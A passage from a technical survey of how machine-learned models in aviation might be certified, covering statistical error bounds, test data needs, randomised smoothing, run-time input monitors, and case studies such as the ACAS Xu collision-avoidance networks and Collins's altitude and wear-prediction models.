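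The bound is loose because it has to hold for every setting of the weights, including those that training would never produce. It also assumes that the developer fixed the architecture before seeing the data, but ordinary tree training chooses the tree's shape to fit the data. An applicant would have to fix the shape in advance or extend the bound to every shape that training could choose.

Loose bounds can still help a developer choose between models. Leboeuf and colleagues used theirs to decide which branches of a tree to remove, and on 25 data sets this clearly beat two standard pruning methods. EASA concedes that the bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, so it allows the applicant to use a separate test set instead.

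### Test sets work the same way for every family

If the test examples played no part in building the model, each test is like tossing a coin with a fixed chance of failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n examples by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, about 15,000 examples are needed. This number is the same for a linear score with three parameters and an image network with 138 million.

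The 15,000 examples have to be independent, but successive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 15,000 frames cover about eight minutes of flight, which is perhaps two or three approaches in the same weather. An applicant would need images from thousands of separate approaches.

Choosing between models also requires more test data. If the developer compares 100 finished models on the same test set and keeps the best, the inequality has to hold for all of them at once, which raises n to about 38,000. If the developer retrains in response to test failures, each round needs a fresh test set, so people would have to label 150,000 images for ten rounds.

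### Failure rates and assurance levels

When a model passes all n independent tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is much lower, about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, as for failure-free flight hours. A model that fails with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. If a detector finds the runway in all 15,000 test images, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 5,000. The failure rates that aviation permits for large aircraft are far lower, and they apply per flight hour.

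| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one test rig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

These limits apply to failures of an aircraft's systems. A design assurance level only determines how much work the developer does, so Level C software does not have to fail less than once in 100,000 hours. An applicant with a learned model can calculate its failure rate, which nobody does for ordinary software, but the rate will be far higher than the limits in the table. The authority then has to decide how to combine this rate with the evidence from the development work, and existing guidance doesn't settle this.

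One way to narrow the difference is to combine several images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), the report of EASA's project with Daedalean, describes a system in which the network processes single images and conventional tracking software handles changes over time. If the detector missed the runway in one image in a hundred, independently each time, it would miss three in a row once in a million. But a fog bank would affect all three images, so the misses would not be independent. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) raised the same problem for software with several separately written versions, arguing that experiments cannot show that the versions fail independently when the target failure rate is extremely low.

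### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned MLEAP partly to find out how applicants could meet LM-04 and LM-14. The researchers selected more than a dozen bounds from several branches of generalisation theory. They tried them on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions.

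Slides EASA (2024) published from a July conference distinguish bounds computed before training from bounds computed afterwards. Bounds computed before training assume the worst case and guarantee nothing for networks with many more weights than examples. Those computed afterwards are tighter but still too high for deep networks. Small networks with large amounts of data did get tight bounds. In *MLEAP Final report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues also report tight bounds for "moderately sized networks" with large amounts of data, but call the results for deep networks inconclusive.

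The project's damage-detection pipeline shows that a bound matters little when there is too little data. The target was 95 per cent accuracy, but the model reached only 41 per cent on lightning strikes and 62 per cent on dents. Adding artificial data has limits. On the clothing pictures, adding rotated and shifted copies reduced the test error until the training set had grown from 60,000 to about 100,000 images. The error then rose as the copies began to outnumber the originals. The MLEAP Consortium attributes this rise to the training data no longer matching the test data.

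The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with simulations, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction, which attaches an error margin to the output of any model. For a model that estimates distance, the developer measures its error on 999 examples kept out of training and uses the 950th smallest error as the margin. The true distance will lie within that margin of the estimate at least 95 per cent of the time. That rate is an average over all inputs, so the margin could hold nearly always in clear air but only half the time in haze.

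### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to prove robustness for any classifier, including one too large for the verifiers that prove local robustness from a network's weights. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the tight form of the result in 2019. The developer defines a smoothed classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the original gives the same answer with probability at least p, where p is above ½, the smoothed answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

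r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.1. The developer estimates p by sampling, so the proof holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent.

Suppose the alert tree alerts whenever d is at most 3 and v is above 5, except in the tiny faulty leaf near d = 1.05 and v = 7.05. With σ = 0.5, adding noise to the input d = 1, v = 7 moves it into the faulty leaf only about once in a thousand tries. The proved distance at this input, from 100,000 samples, is about 1.5, and at d = 1, v = 9 it is larger. Circles of radius 1.42 around these two inputs cover the whole alert rectangle, so the smoothed tree meets the requirement even inside the faulty leaf. The proof uses only the tree's outputs, so a kernel machine or a network that gave the same outputs would get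 the same proof.

The product must then run the smoothed version, which multiplies the computing time by the number of noisy copies. Near the edge of a proved circle, the correct answer may win by only a slight majority, so a vote among a hundred copies could go the wrong way. Smoothing also removes small regions where the original model was right, such as a distant runway that covers a few pixels. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues proved 49 per cent of decisions correct and robust at a distance of 0.5. The distance is more than three times that in the orthogonal-layer results, and the share is higher, but the guarantee is only probabilistic. Like any local proof, it covers only the neighbourhoods of the inputs tried.

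### When service differs from the test data

Generalisation bounds, test-set limits and conformal margins all assume that the development data and the inputs in service are independent samples from the same distribution. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of runways in fog and 0.1 per cent otherwise. If 1 per cent of the test images show fog, the overall miss rate on the test set will be about 0.2 per cent, which is correct for that mix of weather. At an airport where 20 per cent of approaches are foggy, the detector will miss about 2.1 per cent of runways, roughly ten times the test-set rate.

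MLEAP's speech task showed a much larger failure. Airbus had trained a model on recordings from French airports, where it got 11 per cent of words wrong, close to the 10 per cent target. On recordings from other European airports it got 91 per cent wrong. The consortium blames unfamiliar accents, different recording equipment, and names of places and airlines that were missing from the training data. A transformer trained first on other recordings and then on Airbus's got 15 per cent wrong on the French recordings and 29 per cent wrong on the others. A test set drawn only from the French recordings would have favoured the first model, despite its much higher error rate at other airports.

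An applicant can reduce the risk by setting a separate limit for each condition. With ten kinds of weather, about 26,500 test images of each are enough for all ten limits to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence. EASA also suggests dividing the operational design domain into cells, counting the examples in each, and using standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of quantities such as altitude or brightness with the expected one. This works well for a model with a few measured inputs, but EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background for images. In one demonstration, Daedalean's aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter because the helicopters in its training images had rotors mounted on a cone-shaped part.

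Model families also behave differently outside their training data. A tree returns the value of the outermost leaf the input reaches. A Gaussian kernel score approaches the constant b. A ReLU network continues along its last linear piece, so its score and apparent confidence may keep growing.

### Run-time monitors

No test set is guaranteed to match the conditions a system meets in service, so applicants add monitors that check inputs during operation. For the alert model, a few lines of ordinary code can reject distances and speeds outside the approved ranges. For a camera, Cima and colleagues list measures such as average brightness, contrast and the amount of fine detail, each with a permitted range. Rescaling a dark image to normal brightness would satisfy the brightness check without restoring the lost information.

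More elaborate monitors learn what the training images look like. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. One automated taxiing system stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed, if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees about the centreline, or if an autoencoder flags the image. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder, so they did not rely on it for safety.

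False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good images from a camera running at 30 frames per second will raise a false alarm about every three seconds, so the system has to wait for several rejections before it acts. It also needs a safe action to take. Cima and colleagues point out that stopping a taxiing aircraft is easy but may leave it standing on a runway.

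They conclude that monitors cannot generally replace guarantees about the model itself. If a monitor has to be as complex as the network to recognise a bad output, they would put the extra complexity into the network. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, however frequent, and the function would still be unavailable during each one. Daedalean sells learned systems, so it has a reason to prefer this conclusion, but the argument is sound for a runway detector with no independent check.

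Cima and colleagues treat the detector of unfamiliar inputs as part of the safety argument and would analyse it statistically, like the network. An applicant has plenty of ordinary images, so it can easily measure the detector's false alarm rate. Measuring how often the detector misses unfamiliar images is harder, because the test needs a representative sample of situations that the developers failed to foresee. The applicant can test the detector with snow, smoke or a dirty lens, but the result holds only for those conditions.

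## Cases: collision avoidance, cruise level advice and component wear

Researchers have analysed the 45 small neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, more closely than any other trained model meant for an aircraft. The networks replace an existing table of scores, so engineers can check their outputs against the table. Projects without such a reference, including camera systems, need other evidence.

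### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and issues an advisory every second. It can advise "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong one (3 degrees per second). The system looks up a score for each of these five advisories and picks the best. Its designers computed the scores from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

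The complete table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made it 180 times smaller by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly, but it still holds five scores for each of 120 million situations and takes up over 2 gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a version that would run on existing aircraft computers, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough.

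| Representation | Size | Typical error in a score | Situations where the advisory changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A few dozen numbers | 17.9 | Not given |
| Single decision tree | Up to 100 MB | More than 3.0 | Over 6% |
| One neural network | 2.4 MB | 0.92 | 2.0% |

The linear model's typical error is about as large as the spread of the scores, so it does little better than predicting the average. Julian and colleagues ruled out support vector machines without training one, because training time grows at least quadratically with the number of examples. Only decision trees larger than 100 megabytes could match the network's advice. The group did not try ensembles, such as the boosted trees that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later trained for the same task, which might have come closer.

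An error in a score matters only if it changes which advisory ranks first, and the best two scores are often close. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with an asymmetric penalty that was larger when the network underrated the table's best advisory or overrated any other. With an ordinary penalty, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories in 72 to 74 per cent of cases. The asymmetric penalty raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent.

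The network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. Removing weights did not help enough, because errors had doubled by the time 60 per cent were gone. Julian and colleagues instead trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Each is about a fiftieth of the size of the original, and only one runs for each situation, so the system is about as fast as the table. They did this for speed, but it also made later proofs feasible, because each network has five inputs instead of seven and only about 300 units.

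Julian and colleagues also moved one rule out of the networks. If an alert was already under way and the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, the table sharply lowered the score for "clear of conflict". The networks smoothed out this drop, so the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a short formula to apply it to the networks' output. Programmers can verify such a formula under the ordinary software rules.

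In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the table had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.47 in 10,000. The first set of 45 networks had a higher rate, 1.85. After Julian and colleagues moved the penalty and adjusted the training targets, the final set had a rate of 1.45. The final set also alerted slightly less often than the table, but it reversed the direction of its advice in 3.1 per cent of encounters, compared with 2.7 per cent for the table.

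### Ten requirements, checked in 2017 and again in 2026

Average results from simulation cannot rule out a wrong advisory in a situation that nobody simulated. Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the networks and used their solver, Reluplex, to look for violations.

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" keeps a good score | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
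| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 for each | All proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
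| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 for each | All proved |

The 35 violations of the second requirement were acceptable and showed that the requirement was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table's. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. An applicant who gets a counterexample therefore has to judge whether the model or the requirement is wrong, which is easier with a table to consult.

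The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total, and one proof on a single network took 50 hours. Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input region. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that one network's advice stayed the same for changes of up to 0.01 around a chosen input, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

The annual verification competition still uses these networks. Its entrants check the first four requirements on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 problems in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The time limits allowed each tool at most six hours for the whole set. After each retraining, an applicant with networks of this size could now repeat every proof within a working day.

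### What happens once the aircraft turns

Each of these requirements concerns one run of one network, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories, in which each turn the aircraft makes changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked such sequences assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. The real system would face worse conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

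Their method works backwards from the collisions.

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks can receive only finitely many inputs.
2. Divide all the possible collision states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation, into small pieces. The first attempt used about 1.27 million.
3. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and run the networks on those rounded states to see whether they would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
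4. Repeat this second by second. If no earlier state remains, the piece is safe. If the search reaches a state in which the intruder is still out of range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

The search found such paths within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

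The networks satisfy most of the single-step requirements, including the requirement to advise a turn when the intruder is directly ahead. The system can still cause a collision, because the requirements do not cover where the aircraft ends up after a series of turns.

Random simulation is a poor way to find these cases. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

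Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe over a smaller operating range, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. It covers only the rounded system, so an applicant would have to install the rounding step as well. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, they found a collision when using the original networks.

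The method runs the model without analysing its weights, so it should work equally well for a tree ensemble or a kernel machine with few inputs. The main limitation of the results as evidence against the networks is that Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the original table. Some of the collisions may come from the table's scores, in which case a network that copied the table perfectly would reproduce them.

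### Keeping part of the table

In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses the network only where it provably agrees with the table. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the table's grid values divide the input space into boxes. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table. If the verifier cannot confirm this, the aircraft keeps the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small program uses the table if the current situation falls in a stored box, and the network otherwise.

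Damour and colleagues tested 304,000 boxes with fixed speeds and no vertical separation. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases, and the stored entries took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The safety argument treats the table as the specification, so if the hybrid gives the table's advice for every input, the applicant has exhaustively verified it against its requirements.

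Christensen and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, built hybrids for two simplified public versions of the system, HCAS (horizontal turns) and VCAS (climbs and descents). Their program rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so instead of using a verifier they ran the network on every grid point and stored the table's answer wherever the two disagreed. The networks matched the table on 99.65 per cent of grid points for HCAS and 97.77 per cent for VCAS.

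EASA's LM-04 concerns how much worse the model may do on new data. No new data can exist here, so the gap is zero, and the developers can train on the whole table without a separate test set. Christensen and colleagues tried three activation functions and many combinations of depth and width. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 ReLU units. The choice affected only the size of the hybrid, because the hybrid gives correct advice even with a bad network once the program has stored all the network's errors.

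The hybrid's size is harder to defend. The last column below gives the size of a plain list that stores the best advisory for every grid point, using one byte per point.

| System | Networks | Stored corrections | Hybrid | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 2.1 MiB |
| VCAS | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The plain list is smaller than the hybrid in both cases and needs no network. Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with the 4 GiB that an aircraft would need for the ACAS Xu table, which covers far more situations and stores scores as well as advisories. They estimate that a more compact format would cut the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories in each byte would also halve the plain list to about 17 MiB.

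A network could save memory if the table were larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each combination of separation time and previous advisory. They expect a hybrid covering that range to be much larger than theirs, and nobody has yet shown that such a hybrid would fit on an aircraft.

Agreement with the table also has drawbacks. Julian and colleagues found encounters in which the network avoided a near collision and the table did not, because the network interpolated more smoothly between grid points. A hybrid that follows the table everywhere loses these improvements and keeps any faults in the table, but it gives the applicant a requirement that is easy to check.

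### An altitude adviser at level D

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Recommended Cruise Level, Collins Aerospace's cruise altitude adviser, as a simple tool that replaces a computationally intensive algorithm with a compact neural network. Collins and the FAA chose it as a first trial because it only gives recommendations and is therefore level D.

Collins began with a white paper describing the network's architecture and operating conditions, how Collins collected and selected the training data, the training tools and settings, and how accurate and reliable the network was in tests. The approved issue paper that followed applies to several technical standard orders, which set the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment.

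The issue paper settles how to show compliance, but Collins still has to produce the evidence for each product. The FAA did not lower the assurance level because the network is only one component of the software. The published description does not suggest that the agreement required a formal proof.

Collins has not published the number of inputs or layers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the network's size helped. A small network would probably help because engineers can easily convert it into ordinary code and compare that code's output with the trained model's. The best altitude also probably depends on a modest number of measured quantities, such as weight, wind and temperature, so test data can cover their combinations far better than they could cover the possible images from a camera.

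The old algorithm probably helped even more. With such an algorithm, a developer can generate as many correct examples as the project needs, including rare conditions, and can measure the network's error anywhere in the design domain. This removes much of the uncertainty about whether the training data represent service conditions, but the developer still has to check that the algorithm's assumptions hold on the aircraft.

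### Predicting the life of a component

Collins has also worked on networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing or a pump. Airlines could then service the part when needed instead of at fixed intervals. In 2023, Collins and EASA published a joint report, ForMuLA, on using formal methods for learning assurance. Ladner and colleagues describe three wear-prediction networks that Collins contributed to the verification competition to give researchers a realistic aviation problem.

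The input is a window of sensor readings over time. Twenty readings at each of 20 moments, for example, make 400 inputs, and Collins's networks take between 400 and 800. The networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights to each part of the window, and they have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights. Collins chose deep learning because it can find useful patterns in raw sensor data, so engineers don't have to design those features by hand.

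Collins specified three kinds of property:

- **Stability.** Between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent, and the estimate must stay close to its original value.
- **Monotonicity.** Selected inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent in a known direction, and the estimate must move the right way. If the readings show more wear, for example, the predicted life must not get longer.
- **If-then rules.** Whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

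The stability properties let only a few of the 400 inputs vary and fix the rest, so a proof is more feasible than the difficulties with images suggest. The region has at most 16 dimensions, so probably few units are unstable. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN left only three problems without images unsolved, so at most three of the Collins problems went unsolved.

The stability and monotonicity properties are local, each defined around a test point that a program picks at random. The if-then rules are closer to ordinary requirements because an engineer chooses their ranges for their physical meaning. Collins varied the width of these ranges to make some problems harder than others.

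The monotonicity requirement needs no exact reference. Nobody has a formula for how many hours a worn bearing has left, but engineers know that more wear cannot mean a longer life. If this held for every value of the wear inputs, they could also build it into the architecture by restricting the signs of the weights, as in the monotone alert network. Proving it after training allows the network to behave differently where the engineers are less sure.

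The harm from a wrong estimate depends on how the airline uses it. If mechanics still inspect the part on the old schedule, an overestimate does little harm. Collins also expects the technology to eliminate or postpone some inspections, which is the source of much of the saving. An applicant seeking approval for that use would need much stronger evidence for the network, because the inspection would no longer be there as a fallback.

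### Traffic cameras and runway overruns

PilotEye, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed with the US avionics maker Avidyne, uses cameras to look for other aircraft, birds and parachutes. It can find a glider that carries no transmitter and so does not appear on other traffic displays. In October 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article in the magazine of the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reported that Daedalean was seeking certification from the FAA and EASA at the same time so that the two authorities could follow each other's reviews.

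PilotEye had passed two of four audits, and the third was due to start in the summer of 2025. The FAA's software audits normally cover plans, development, verification and the finished product, in that order. PilotEye's first two audits would therefore have come before the authorities judged whether the test evidence was sufficient, which is the hardest question for a network with no written specification. AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

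Cima and colleagues also used visual traffic detection as the worked example for their statistical bounds, monitors and tracking software. They include a disclaimer that the study creates no expectation of future approval.

EASA may approve a different function first. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first applications to be in runway overrun alerting, followed by traffic detection, all within twelve months. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Neither source reports an approval.

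Runway overrun alerting is a natural first candidate because engineers can compare a trained model with the performance models they already have for calculating whether an aircraft can stop on the remaining runway. The calculation depends on quantities such as speed, height, wind and runway length. Engineers can't make such a comparison for a model that has to recognise a glider from a few pixels of a camera image.

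### Which features made the evidence possible

| Project | Inputs | Reference to compare with | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 measured quantities | The score table | The aircraft may turn towards the intruder |
| Cruise level adviser | Not published | The algorithm it replaces | The pilot can ignore the advice |
| Component wear | 400 to 800 sensor readings | Recorded wear data | Inspections may catch the error, if they continue |
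| PilotEye | Camera images | None | The pilot and other traffic systems may still see the aircraft |

The strongest evidence comes from the projects with a reference function. Katz and colleagues used the table to decide whether a counterexample was a fault, and Christensen and colleagues used it to check every grid point. Werner and colleagues note that the main drawback of relying on networks alone for this task is that the compression loses some of the table's data. An applicant with a reference can measure that loss, but must also explain why the aircraft needs a trained model at all. The reason has to be a saving in memory or computing time, as it was for ACAS Xu and the cruise level adviser.

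Exhaustive searches were possible for ACAS Xu because it has few inputs, but the wear networks show that proving a property depends more on how many inputs can vary at once within the region the requirement covers than on the total number. An applicant with 800 sensor readings can still prove useful properties if each property involves only a few of those readings.

A fallback limits the harm an error can do, which reduces the assurance level and the amount of evidence required, as it did for the altitude adviser. PilotEye's case is less clear. If it misses a glider, the pilot should be no worse off than without it, but only if the pilot keeps looking out of the window as carefully as before. An applicant who relies on a human fallback would need evidence about how people behave after months of using the system.

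The companies and authorities also chose these functions partly because they were easy to assess, so success with them is little evidence about harder ones. Ease of proof does not guarantee approval. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic. If an authority agreed, the cap at level C would exclude even a hybrid that matched its table at every grid point. By contrast, the cruise level adviser, at level D, already has an agreed route to approval, although nobody has published a proof for it.
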